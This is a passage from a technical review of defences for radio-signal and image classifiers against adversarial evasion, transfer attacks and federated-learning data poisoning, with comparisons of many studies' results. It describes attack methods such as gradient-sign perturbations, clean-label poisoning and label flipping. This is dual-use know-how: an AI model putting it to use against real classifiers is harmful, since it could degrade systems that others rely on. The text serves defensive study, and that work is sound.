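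*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a network deception game. The defender places a honeypot, a decoy that traps intruders, on one of 16 network nodes, and the attacker chooses a node to attack. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy left five nodes equally attractive to the attacker. With ties broken in the defender's favour, the defender's payoff was −76.92, but simulated quantal attackers spread their attacks over the tied nodes and reduced it to between −77.41 and −77.45.

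The team then computed quantal strategies for six assumed values of $\lambda$ and tested each against six true values. Over four versions of the game, the quantal strategy beat the ordinary one in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed $\lambda$ was wrong by a factor of 100. The advantage in the main game was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1% of the payoff. The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's abstract come from a separate set of parameter variations, not from this game. With an older scoring system for the same network's vulnerabilities, however, ties lowered the ordinary strategy's payoff by about 17 points.

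Rahman and colleagues also tested one quantal strategy against 18 attackers, many of which followed other decision rules. It did better than the ordinary strategy against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and slightly worse against four. Those four, against which it lost 0.12 to 0.24 points, put most or all of their weight on a single best response. More erratic attackers aren't always easier to handle. In an eight-node game, the most damaging quantal attacker had a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the second-lowest value shown, because it made enough mistakes to upset the defender's plan but still favoured valuable targets.

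These results don't show that a defender needs quantal response, because the experiments did not include a Stackelberg strategy with a safety margin. The quantal response model also needs a value for $\lambda$, which depends on the payoff units and so does not carry over from one game to another. A radio attacker that uses gradient search may make quite different errors, such as missing the same strong perturbation every time. Every attacker in the experiments chose from the same list of nodes, so they tested new decision rules but not new attacks.

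### A finite menu of transfer attacks

A defender can also narrow the problem to attacks that are cheap to carry out. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, considered attackers who download a public image classifier, compute a perturbation against it and try the result on the defender's private network. Each combination of a public model and an attack algorithm is one strategy, so the attacker has a finite menu. The defender trains a single network by solving

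$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}}),y\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the image altered by attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that attack's weight. The altered images do not depend on $\theta$, so the defender can compute them once before training.

The team first solved a zero-sum Nash game in which the defender mixed four networks, each trained against one public model. The equilibrium accuracy was 73.0%. One network trained against all four attacks with equal weights had an accuracy of at least 90.4% under each. The team knew of no efficient way to solve the game over all possible weights $\theta$, so it used rules of thumb to choose the attacks and their weights.

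The final networks trained on three or four attacks, and the team tested them on 264, from 24 public models and 11 algorithms. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging attack in each group:

| | Attacks used in training | All 264 attacks | Clean images | Clean images, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 88.6% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 76.2% | 81.5% |
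| ImageNet | 70.6% | 63.0% | 78.6% | 80.4% |

The most damaging of the 264 attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0%. If their accuracy under the training attacks was also close to zero, the defence retained about 98%, 97% and 89% of its benefit. On CIFAR-10, the best comparable network with white-box adversarial training reached only 68.8% under the same 264 attacks and 85.3% on clean images.

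This transfer depended on training with a varied set of models. The public models fell into four groups by training method, and the CIFAR-10 defence trained on one from each. Leaving out the model trained to resist image corruption reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while training on all 24 models instead of four added only about one point. Perturbations from the same group also tended to point in similar directions, so many of the "unseen" attacks closely resembled those in training.

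The benefit disappears when the attacker knows more. A white-box PGD attack reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%. An attacker that could query the CIFAR-10 network 1,000 times reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Sitawarin and colleagues rely on other safeguards to stop such attackers, such as keeping the weights secret and adding noise to hinder queries. They also assume that the attacker cannot train its own surrogate, but many of the radio attackers described earlier train one on signals they record over the air.

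## Tests of hardened radio classifiers against unfamiliar evasion attacks

Several teams have tested hardened modulation classifiers on evasion attacks that differ from those in training. None derived its defence from a Nash or Stackelberg game between attacker and defender, although some used mathematics that resembles a game. Most of the tests use RadioML 2016.10a, a public set of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 modulation schemes, 128 I/Q pairs per signal and SNRs from −20 to 18 dB.

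An attack that is new to a classifier can still closely resemble those used in its training. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without a random start, all move the signal along the sign of the gradient, up to a fixed limit. The momentum iterative method (MIM) does the same but carries part of each step's direction into the next. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If a classifier was trained on FGSM, PGD is therefore closer to its training attacks than DeepFool is, though both still rely on gradients.

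### What the attacker knows and when it transmits

In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) measured how much less effective attacks become when the attacker knows less about the classifier. They used the RadioML signals and a protocol-recognition dataset of 15,000 simulated windows of Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals. Each window had 512 I/Q pairs, at an SNR of 15 dB.

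They compared a white-box attacker with five less informed ones. Four of these differ in what they know about the network, as the table shows. The fifth trains its surrogate on signals received over its own channel. The figures are accuracies of an undefended recurrent protocol classifier, which scored about 91% without an attack:

| What the attacker knows | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 12.8% | 8.1% |
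| The full design, but not the trained weights | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| The number and types of layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| Only the general type of network | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing about the network | 48.4% | 77.0% |

FGSM had a PSR of −12.1 dB throughout. DeepFool's algorithm determines its PSR, which was between −12.1 and −10.2 dB in the first four rows and −20 dB in the last. DeepFool is the stronger attack when the attacker has full knowledge, but the weaker one when the surrogate's weights differ from the defender's. This is because it stops just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, and even a slightly different network has a different boundary. A defence can therefore appear effective against a transferred DeepFool attack only because the attack transfers badly.

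Poor timing also weakened the attacks. On the protocol data, shifting an FGSM perturbation by a single sample made it much less effective, and its effectiveness levelled off at a shift of about 100 samples. On RadioML, which has shorter windows, it levelled off at about 10. Misaligned perturbations generally still did more harm than noise of equal power, except for a weak perturbation on RadioML, which did no more harm than noise after a shift of 10 samples.

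An intermittent attacker sends only part of each perturbation, to save power and avoid detection. Leaving out up to 50 of the 512 samples hardly weakened the attack on the protocol classifier. With 300 samples missing, the attack still did more harm than noise of equal power. Zhang and colleagues ran all these tests on undefended classifiers, so the results don't show how well a hardened classifier copes with a poorly informed or badly timed attacker.

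### Training for several perturbation strengths

Zhang and colleagues began their defence with ordinary adversarial training on RadioML, retraining a convolutional classifier on equal numbers of clean signals and FGSM signals with $\epsilon=0.005$. At an SNR of 16 dB, this improved accuracy under FGSM attacks with $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.005. But when the same attack was much weaker than in training, and so should have been easier to resist, the retrained classifier could do worse than the original.

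Their solution first uses a recurrent network to estimate whether the attack strength $\epsilon$ is 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, then labels the signal with a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator was right 72% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. It recognised only 69% of clean signals as clean and sent the rest to classifiers trained for attacks.

At high SNR, the two-step defence raised accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack ($\epsilon=0.005$) from about 10% to about 60%. On clean signals, the defended classifier was about 76% accurate at high SNR, and it was less accurate than the original mainly between −10 and 10 dB. The 50-point gain applies to a very strong perturbation. The team measured a PSR of −10 dB at $\epsilon=0.002$ and expects a detector to notice attacks above that level. Because power grows with $\epsilon^2$, the PSR at $\epsilon=0.005$ is about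 −2 dB, which means the perturbation has more than 60% of the signal's power.

The abstract reports these gains against an attacker with perfect knowledge. But in the procedure the paper describes, the attacker copies the original network and the defender then retrains, so the attacker's knowledge is of a network no longer in use. A full test would let the attacker compute its perturbation against the estimator and the retrained classifiers together.

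Training on FGSM gave little protection against DeepFool. At SNRs above 0 dB, the FGSM-trained defence was 8 percentage points more accurate than the original classifier under DeepFool. The same defence trained on DeepFool reached 57% accuracy at high SNR, about 40 points above the original, which is about five times the gain from FGSM training.

### Meta-learning across surrogates and channels

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacks at hand. In Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, the aim is instead to find weights from which the classifier can quickly adapt to a new attack. They used meta-learning, which treats each attack as a separate task. Task $i$ pairs an attack algorithm with a surrogate, and its perturbed signals form a support set and a query set. The main version of the method makes a trial update on the support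 set and then judges it on the query set:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i').$$

The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second gradient accounts for how the starting weights $\theta$ affect the result of the trial update. Like a Stackelberg game, this is a two-level problem, but the lower level is the defender's own retraining. The attacks come from fixed surrogates and do not change with $\theta$, like the set of transfer attacks that *PUBDEF* used for images.

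The team used five attack algorithms: FGSM, PGD, MIM, Carlini–Wagner and a method that computes one universal perturbation from the main directions of variation in the data. Combining these with 11 surrogate architectures gave 55 pairings, of which 50 were used for training and five for testing. Each algorithm appears in 11 pairings, so all five algorithms remained in the training set. The test attacks, which the paper calls "completely unseen", therefore used familiar algorithms with different surrogates, and the test doesn't show whether the defence transfers to a new attack method.

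In a more demanding test, the team trained the classifier on RadioML 2016.10a and tested it on RadioML 2018.01a, a larger dataset with longer signals and harsher simulated channels. They used the seven modulation schemes that the two datasets share, and generated the test attacks with new surrogates trained on the 2018 data.

Once deployed, the classifier could adapt with the help of a few labelled pilot signals, whose modulation the receiver already knows. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only these. Domain adaptation also uses the unlabelled signals that arrive. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell which dataset a signal's features came from, and the classifier's feature layers learn to prevent this while still supporting correct labels:

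$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \big[L_{\text{old}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)+L_{\text{new}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)-L_{\text{domain}}(\theta_f,\theta_d)\big].$$

Here $\theta_f$ are the weights of the feature layers, $\theta_y$ those of the output layer and $\theta_d$ those of the discriminator. The first two losses measure classification errors on the old and new data, and the third measures the discriminator's errors. The defender controls both sides of this min-max problem.

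The accuracies under attack on the 2018 data were:

| Initial training | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, 10 labelled signals per class | Domain adaptation, 10 labelled signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals only | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learned adversarial training | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

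Meta-learning beat ordinary adversarial training by 12 to 13 points in every column, and domain adaptation added about six points to either. With domain adaptation, the meta-learned classifier was as accurate with five labelled signals per class as the ordinary one was with 15. Its initial training took 610 seconds, compared with 420 for the ordinary one.

The paper describes the ordinary version only as training on clean and perturbed data. If that version used fewer than 50 pairings, some of the advantage comes from more varied training attacks rather than from the two-level method.

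The first column is the best test of an unfamiliar attack. In the other two columns, the signals used for adaptation already contain the attacker's perturbation, so the classifier adapts to the attack before being tested on it. It could not do this if the attacker stayed silent during the pilot signals.

Owfi and colleagues report neither the strength of the perturbations nor the accuracy on clean signals, so any loss of clean accuracy from the defence is unknown, as is its benefit under attack alone. A classifier trained on clean signals scored 20.4% on the new data, but the unfamiliar channel, as well as the attack, may have lowered that score. Accuracy on clean signals from the 2018 data would separate the two effects.

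### Removing the samples that mislead the classifier

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, used a concept from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. It divides a joint payoff among players according to how much each contributes. Here the players are the I and Q values of a signal, and the payoff is the classifier's score $f$ for the correct label. For the set $F$ of all these values, the contribution of value $i$ is

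$$\Phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the score when value $i$ is added to a subset $S$ of the others, and the sum averages this change over all orders in which the values could be added. A negative $\Phi_i$ means the value pushes the classifier away from the correct label. The attacker is not a player, so the defence is not based on a game between attacker and defender.

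Since a signal has 256 values, the exact sum has far too many terms. The team approximated it with the network's gradients at points between the signal and a set of reference signals. The defence, SHAP-AFT, then works as follows:

1. A detector decides whether a signal is under attack. Signals that appear clean go to the original classifier.
2. The defender collects labelled signals that have been through the same attack and averages the contributions at each of the 128 sample positions.
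3. It deletes the positions with the most negative averages from every attacked signal.
4. It fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with these positions missing.

The tests used RadioML 2016.10a at SNRs above 7 dB. For the gradient-sign attacks, the fine-tuning signals had $\epsilon=0.025$, while the test attacks reached $\epsilon=0.1$, which is 16 times the power. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the defence raised accuracy by about 25 points under FGSM, 51 under BIM and 34 under PGD. The detector passed about 97% of clean signals to the original classifier, so the defence can lower clean accuracy by at most about three points.

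These results show transfer to stronger attacks more clearly than to new attack methods. The version with the 51-point gain under BIM, for example, had also trained on BIM. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned on one attack at a time and averaged accuracy over FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Deleting positions raised the average whichever attack they trained on, and training on PGD gave the best average. But each average includes the training attack, so high accuracy on that attack could hide low accuracy on the other three.

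Step 2 also requires labelled signals that have been through the current attack, but the defender needs only a small sample. Using 40 signals instead of 330 lowered accuracy by about 9% at $\epsilon=0.1$ and made almost no difference under weaker attacks.

Dong and colleagues ran one test of ordinary adversarial training on a different kind of attack, using Carlini–Wagner against classifiers trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD. A defence that adds random noise did better than all of these classifiers. SHAP-AFT beat every other defence by more than 20 points, but they had fine-tuned it on Carlini–Wagner signals. A fair comparison would train all the defences on the same attacks.

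### Cleaning signals without examples of an attack

Every attack is unfamiliar to a defence trained only on clean signals. One such defence, in *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* (2026), uses an autoencoder to clean each signal before it reaches a trained classifier. The autoencoder compresses the signal into a small set of activations, suppresses any that exceed a threshold calculated from their statistics, keeps only the most significant of the rest, and rebuilds the signal from them. The defence does not use a game-theoretic model to choose its settings.

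Training proceeds in three stages towards the loss

$$L=L_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{sparse}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{consis}}.$$

In the first stage, the autoencoder minimises only the reconstruction error $L_{\text{recon}}$. The second stage adds a penalty for using many activations, and the third adds a penalty for changing the meaning of the signal. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ increase gradually, so the autoencoder learns to reproduce signals before it learns to discard parts of them.

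The experiments used 12 simulated digital modulation schemes with multipath fading, in which copies of a signal arrive by several paths. Accuracy under attack was:

| Classifier | White-box, targeted | White-box, untargeted | Black-box, targeted | Black-box, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Transformer | 83.2% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

The autoencoder may contribute little to these high figures. Removing it lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.0% for the convolutional classifier and 2.4% for the transformer. Either another part of the framework provides most of the protection, or the attacks would have done little harm even without a defence.

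The reported attack success rates do not settle the question. For untargeted attacks, they equal 100% minus the accuracy, apart from rounding, so they include signals the classifier would have misclassified without an attack. The white-box results are meaningful only if the attacker computed gradients through both the autoencoder and the classifier. Even then, the threshold and selection steps can obstruct a gradient search without removing the weakness it could otherwise find.

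### Time samples and frequency features

A receiver can also present the same signal to its classifiers in different forms. The discrete Fourier transform turns $\ell$ time samples $r[k]$ into $\ell$ frequency components:

$$R[p]=\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1}r[k]\,e^{-j2\pi pk/\ell}.$$

The transform is reversible, so it does not remove a perturbation. It protects the classifier only because a network trained on frequency components responds to different changes in the signal.

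Suppose an attacker computes the gradient $g_T$ of a time-domain network's loss and sends a perturbation of energy $P$ in that direction. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of a frequency-domain network's loss with respect to its own input, and let the matrix $J$ represent the transform. To first order, the frequency network's loss changes by

$$\Delta L\approx\sqrt{P}\,\lVert J^{\top}g_F\rVert_2\cos\varphi,$$

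where $\varphi$ is the angle between $g_T$ and $J^{\top}g_F$. An attack designed for the frequency network would have $\cos\varphi=1$. If the two directions were unrelated, $\cos\varphi$ would typically be about 1/16 for a signal with 256 real values, and the attacker would need about 256 times the power for the same first-order effect. Two networks that learn the same task usually have something in common, so the real penalty is smaller.

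Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, measured this effect on four modulation schemes from each RadioML dataset, at an SNR of 18 dB. On the 2016 data, a convolutional network that used time samples fell from about 99% accuracy to 39.1% under FGSM at a PSR of −13 dB. A network of the same design with frequency input was still 89.5% accurate under the same perturbation. In the other direction, an attack on a frequency-based network with convolutional and recurrent layers reduced its accuracy to 31.0%, while the time-based version remained at 94.3%.

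The protection depends on the network's design. On the 2018 data at −8 dB, the frequency-based convolutional network again held up well: it scored 87.2%, compared with 43.8% for the network under direct attack. For the combined design, the corresponding figures were only 40.4% and 25.9%.

Sahay and colleagues used these findings to build an assorted deep ensemble of eight networks, four for each form of input, with convolutional and combined designs. Each network trained on noisy copies of the signals but no adversarial ones, so all the test attacks were new to it. The ensemble averages the networks' outputs. Unlike the random mixtures described earlier, it always gives the same signal the same label, and its design doesn't use a game-theoretic model.

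For the test, the attacker used a separate convolutional network as its surrogate. The table shows accuracy on the 2016 data under a BIM attack on time samples at a PSR of −10 dB:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Ensemble with one design and one form of input | 25.9% |
| One network trained with added noise | 47.9% |
| One network on features from an autoencoder | 65.3% |
| Assorted ensemble | 90.5% |

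The difference between the two ensembles shows that the variety of the networks matters much more than their number. The assorted ensemble lost almost no accuracy at PSRs below −16 dB, so it appears to lose little accuracy on clean signals for these four schemes. On the 2018 data, however, it did only about as well as the single network with the autoencoder.

The ensemble also kept an accuracy of at least 93.3% at every setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a different kind of method, but some settings tested it very little. Raising the attack's confidence parameter should make its perturbations transfer better. At the highest value, however, the attacker's own surrogate was still 94.1% accurate under the attack on time samples, so the attack had failed before any defence was involved.

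Zhang and colleagues later tried a similar ensemble on all 11 modulation schemes in RadioML 2016.10a. At SNRs above −8 dB, a convolutional network trained on frequency components was less accurate than one trained on time samples, even without an attack. Under FGSM with $\epsilon=0.001$, the ensemble reached nearly 50% accuracy at high SNR and the two-step defence more than 60%. Only the two-step defence had been trained for this attack, but the ensemble was more accurate at SNRs from −10 to 5 dB.

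Zhang and colleagues suggest that the transform may lose timing information that matters for amplitude modulation, which the earlier test on these data did not include. More classes also generally make the task harder. Sahay and colleagues had chosen four schemes that networks could recognise equally well from either form of input, which favours an ensemble that combines the two.

The ensemble's main limitation is that it may not withstand an attacker who knows its networks. The transform is linear and easy to differentiate, so such an attacker can compute one gradient for the whole ensemble. All the results above are for black-box attackers and don't include a white-box attack on the ensemble.

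### Certified protection up to a fixed size

All the results so far depend on which attacks the experimenters happened to try. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee against every perturbation below a certain size, whatever the method or the attacker's knowledge. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a signal, runs an ordinary classifier $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common label:

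$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

A small perturbation barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so it can change only a small share of the votes. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the result stays the same for all perturbations with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

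and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is $1.28\sigma$. The guarantee says only that the label will not change, so a wrong label can be certified too. Experimenters therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only signals whose certified label is also correct.

In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) combined randomized smoothing with a low-pass filter for the RadioML 2016.10a dataset. They found that clean signals concentrate their energy at low frequencies, while FGSM and PGD perturbations spread theirs more widely. On average, the filter removed 1.9 dB of the signal and 2.5 dB of the perturbation. It did harm for one scheme, single-sideband amplitude modulation, removing 9.8 dB of the signal and only 3.0 dB of the perturbation.

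The guarantee depends on whether the noise or the filter comes first. If the noise comes first, the filter becomes part of $f$ and the formula for $R$ still holds. If the filter comes first, the radius is $R/K$, where $K$ is the largest factor by which the filter can magnify the difference between two signals. A filter that passes low frequencies at full strength has $K=1$, so it does not enlarge the radius directly. An attacker can put its whole perturbation into frequencies the filter passes, as the transmitter did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Filtering can still help indirectly if it makes the classifier more consistent on noisy signals, which raises $p_A$.

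The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. The team used 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if every copy receives the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$.

The paper gives $\sigma=0.001$ but also calls this number the variance, which leaves the size of the certified radius unclear. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, the largest possible radius is 0.0032. If it is the variance, $\sigma$ is about 0.032 and the largest possible radius is 0.10, a difference of 30 dB in perturbation power. The test attacks included sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The certificate covers none of these if 0.001 is the standard deviation, but could cover all of them if it is the variance.

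In tests without the certificate, combining filtering and noise raised accuracy by an average of 19.4% under FGSM and 18.2% under PGD. The defence still worked at larger perturbation sizes, where adversarial training had lost most of its effect. It used no attacks in training and was not derived from a game-theoretic model. But Zhang, Zhong and colleagues chose the filter's cutoff by comparing accuracy under attacks, including FGSM, so these test attacks did influence the design.

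The guarantee covers the perturbation as received, not as transmitted, as in the earlier linear example. According to *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, the main obstacle to certified defences in wireless systems is that it is difficult to set a meaningful bound on the attacker. Certification is also slow because the classifier has to process 10,000 copies of each signal.

### Attacks designed for real channels

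The defence studies use simple models of the attacker's channel. Sahay and colleagues assume the perturbation arrives unchanged, and Owfi and colleagues add it directly to the received signal. These simplifications help the attacker, but they leave out attacks that account for the channel in advance.

Two attack studies concentrate on this problem, but neither derives a defence from a game. Bahramali and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a generator that produces many different perturbations without needing to see the current signal. The attacker therefore does not need precise timing, and a defender cannot simply learn one fixed pattern and subtract it. The attacks remained effective against the defences tested, including adversarial training. Restuccia and colleagues (2020), in *Hacking the Waveform*, examined how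 a channel alters an adversarial waveform and how an attacker can allow for this while keeping the communication usable.

A generator trained over many channels and time shifts optimises average damage under uncertainty, whereas the FGSM and PGD attacks in the defence studies optimise damage to one known signal. A classifier that resists PGD at its input might not resist the generator's perturbations. The studies described here did not test *SHAP-AFT*, the meta-learned classifier or the assorted ensemble against them.

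### Comparisons missing from these studies

None of these studies tests a game-derived defence and ordinary adversarial training on the same unfamiliar attacks, so they cannot show whether deriving a defence from a game helps it transfer. Their results cannot be combined to answer this question, because the studies use 4, 7, 11 or 12 modulation schemes, different SNR ranges, and $\epsilon$ values on different scales.

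A direct comparison would need the same networks, signals and perturbation power for every defence. One defender could train a single classifier on PGD. Another could train several classifiers, measure each under FGSM and PGD, and calculate the equilibrium probabilities for switching among them. The experimenters would then test both defences on DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a universal perturbation, which neither defender had used in the design. The comparison would also need an attacker with full knowledge of each finished defence who computes new perturbations against it, treating the switching classifiers as a single target.

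The comparison would need two further controls. A mixture with equal probabilities would show whether any advantage came from solving the game or just from having several classifiers. A single classifier trained on both FGSM and PGD would show whether the advantage came from the wider range of training attacks. In *PUBDEF*'s image experiments, such a classifier beat the equilibrium mixture.

Results on "unseen" attacks would also be more informative if training left out a whole family of attacks. Owfi and colleagues could repeat their experiment without any Carlini–Wagner pairings in training and then test on those alone. Reporting the perturbation power and the clean accuracy on both datasets would show how much of the remaining error comes from the attack, how much comes from the new channel, and how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

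## Poisoned training data and attackers that adapt

In each test above, the defender trained on unpoisoned data and the attack method stayed the same. A poisoner corrupts the training data, and an adaptive attacker changes its method in response to the defence. Most game-theoretic models of poisoning are Nash games, and much of the work on adaptive attackers in radio uses no game model.

### Deciding whom to train with

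Federated learning trains one model on data from many devices, called clients, without collecting the data in one place. A server sends each client the current model. The client trains it on its own data and returns only the new weights, which the server averages with those from other clients to make the next version. This suits signal classification because sensors in different places receive signals through different channels, and sending weights usually takes less capacity than sending recordings. But the server never sees the data, so it cannot check the labels. If one client trains on mislabelled signals, averaging spreads its errors to all the others.

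*Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2023) models poisoning as a Nash game between an attacker and a server. The clients train a neural network with 14,626 parameters to distinguish BPSK from QPSK. Each client has 1,000 samples, each consisting of 16 phase shifts and 16 power values. The attacker picks clients and changes the labels in their training data, at a cost of $c_A$ per client. The server chooses which clients to admit, at a cost of $c_D$ per client for computing and communication.

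Let $U_{k|i}$ be the shared model's accuracy after 100 rounds if the server admits $i$ clients, $k$ of them poisoned. In the simulations, accuracy falls as $k$ rises, and for a given $k$ it rises with $i$. If the attacker poisons $m$ of the $n$ clients, the best and worst possible admissions let in

$$k_{\text{best}}=\max(m+i-n,\,0),\qquad k_{\text{worst}}=\min(m,i)$$

poisoned clients. These two cases bound the server's payoff. With ten clients, three of them poisoned and six admitted, $k$ is 0 at best and 3 at worst.

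In the game itself, the attacker picks its $m$ clients at random, so $k$ varies by chance. Its probability is

$$\Pr(k)=\binom{m}{k}\binom{n-m}{i-k}\Big/\binom{n}{i},$$

and the server's payoff is the average accuracy minus the cost of admission:

$$U_D(i,m)=\sum_k\Pr(k)\,U_{k|i}-c_D\,i.$$

The attacker's payoff is the negative of the same average accuracy, minus $m\,c_A$. The team looked for an equilibrium in which neither side randomises over these numbers, and such an equilibrium may not exist.

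For two clients, the team did let both sides randomise. Suppose the server admits each client with probability $q$ and the attacker poisons each with probability $p$. If $A_2(p)$ and $A_1(p)$ are the average accuracies with two clients and with one, an equilibrium with $q$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$q\,\big[A_2(p)-A_1(p)\big]+(1-q)\,\big[A_1(p)-U_{0|0}\big]=c_D.$$

The accuracy gained from one more client then equals the cost of admitting it. Likewise, the damage from poisoning one more client equals $c_A$. When the admission cost rises, the server admits clients less often and the attacker poisons them more often. The server's payoff per client falls as the number of clients in the system grows.

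The server can use the game to decide how many clients to admit, but not which ones. In the ten-client example, a server that admits six at random lets in 1.8 poisoned clients on average and avoids all three once in 30 attempts. A detector for poisoned clients could help the server choose, but the game doesn't include one. The accuracies $U_{k|i}$ also apply only to attacks that change labels. An attacker that returned specially computed weights might do more damage per client, and the server would need new measurements to find the equilibrium.

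Two other federated-learning papers use games for different decisions. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) uses a Nash game in which malicious clients choose how heavily to poison and the server chooses how sharply to cut the weight of suspicious clients. At equilibrium, the attackers limit their poisoning to keep some influence on the averaged model. *Stackelberg Game Based Performance Optimization in Digital Twin Assisted Federated Learning* (Wu, Fang and Wang, 2025) uses a Stackelberg game between clients and server, but that game concerns delay and energy, and a separate reputation score screens out poisoners.

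An attacker can also poison training data without changing the labels. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that detect false safety messages between vehicles, using speeds and positions rather than radio waveforms. The attacker takes 10% of the genuine messages at each compromised vehicle and overwrites their most informative features with extreme values typical of false messages. These messages keep their "genuine" labels, so the classifier learns to accept false messages with those values. Its accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changes.

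The defence scores each message labelled genuine by how much it resembles false ones, then relabels or removes the most suspicious. It kept the attack's success rate low, but part of the score counts near-identical messages, which this attack produces because it writes the same values every time. An attacker that varied the values slightly would avoid that part of the score.

### Preparing for many attackers and adapting to one

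Each of these poisoning games assumes one known attack method. In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) instead train a federated-learning server against a distribution of simulated attackers, then let it adapt to the attacker it faces. Their experiments use images (MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), not radio signals.

An attacker's type $\xi$ consists of its goal, its method and its settings, such as the trigger for a backdoor. The defender assigns a probability distribution $Q$ to the types it knows about. In every training round, the defender's policy takes the current shared model as input and selects how to combine the clients' updates and how to clean up the finished model. This choice is compressed to three numbers. The defender's policy has weights $\theta$, and the policy of an attacker of type $\xi$ has weights $\phi_\xi$. Over a whole training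 run, the defender and attacker collect total rewards $J_D$ and $J_A$, respectively.

In an ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender's policy stays the same even when the attacker's updates reveal its type. Li and colleagues therefore have the defender commit to a starting policy and a rule for changing it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J_D\big(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),\,\phi_\xi^*,\,\xi\big)\Big],$$

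$$\phi_\xi^*\in\arg\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J_A\big(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),\,\phi,\,\xi\big)\Big]\quad\text{for every }\xi.$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of a training run under attack, $\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau)$ is the gradient estimated from it, and $\eta$ is the step size. A solution is a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium. The starting policy only has to perform well after the gradient step, as with the meta-learned modulation classifier, and the attacker responds to the adapted policy.

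The server first builds a simulation. It has only 100 trusted images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10, so it uses a generative model to produce more. For attacks it does not know, it substitutes attackers that learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try out actions and keep those that earn the most reward over a whole run. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of attacker types from $Q$.
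2. For each type, simulate a run and adapt the policy with one gradient step, from $\theta$ to $\theta_\xi$.
3. Hold $\theta_\xi$ fixed and improve the attacker's policy with many gradient steps.
4. Compute the gradient of the defender's reward at $\theta_\xi$ against the improved attacker.
5. Average these gradients over the batch and move $\theta$ in that direction.

Step 3 makes the procedure a Stackelberg method because the attacker comes close to its best response before the defender moves. Step 4 approximates the gradient by ignoring how $\theta$ affects the adaptation in step 2. Computing the exact gradient would require second derivatives.

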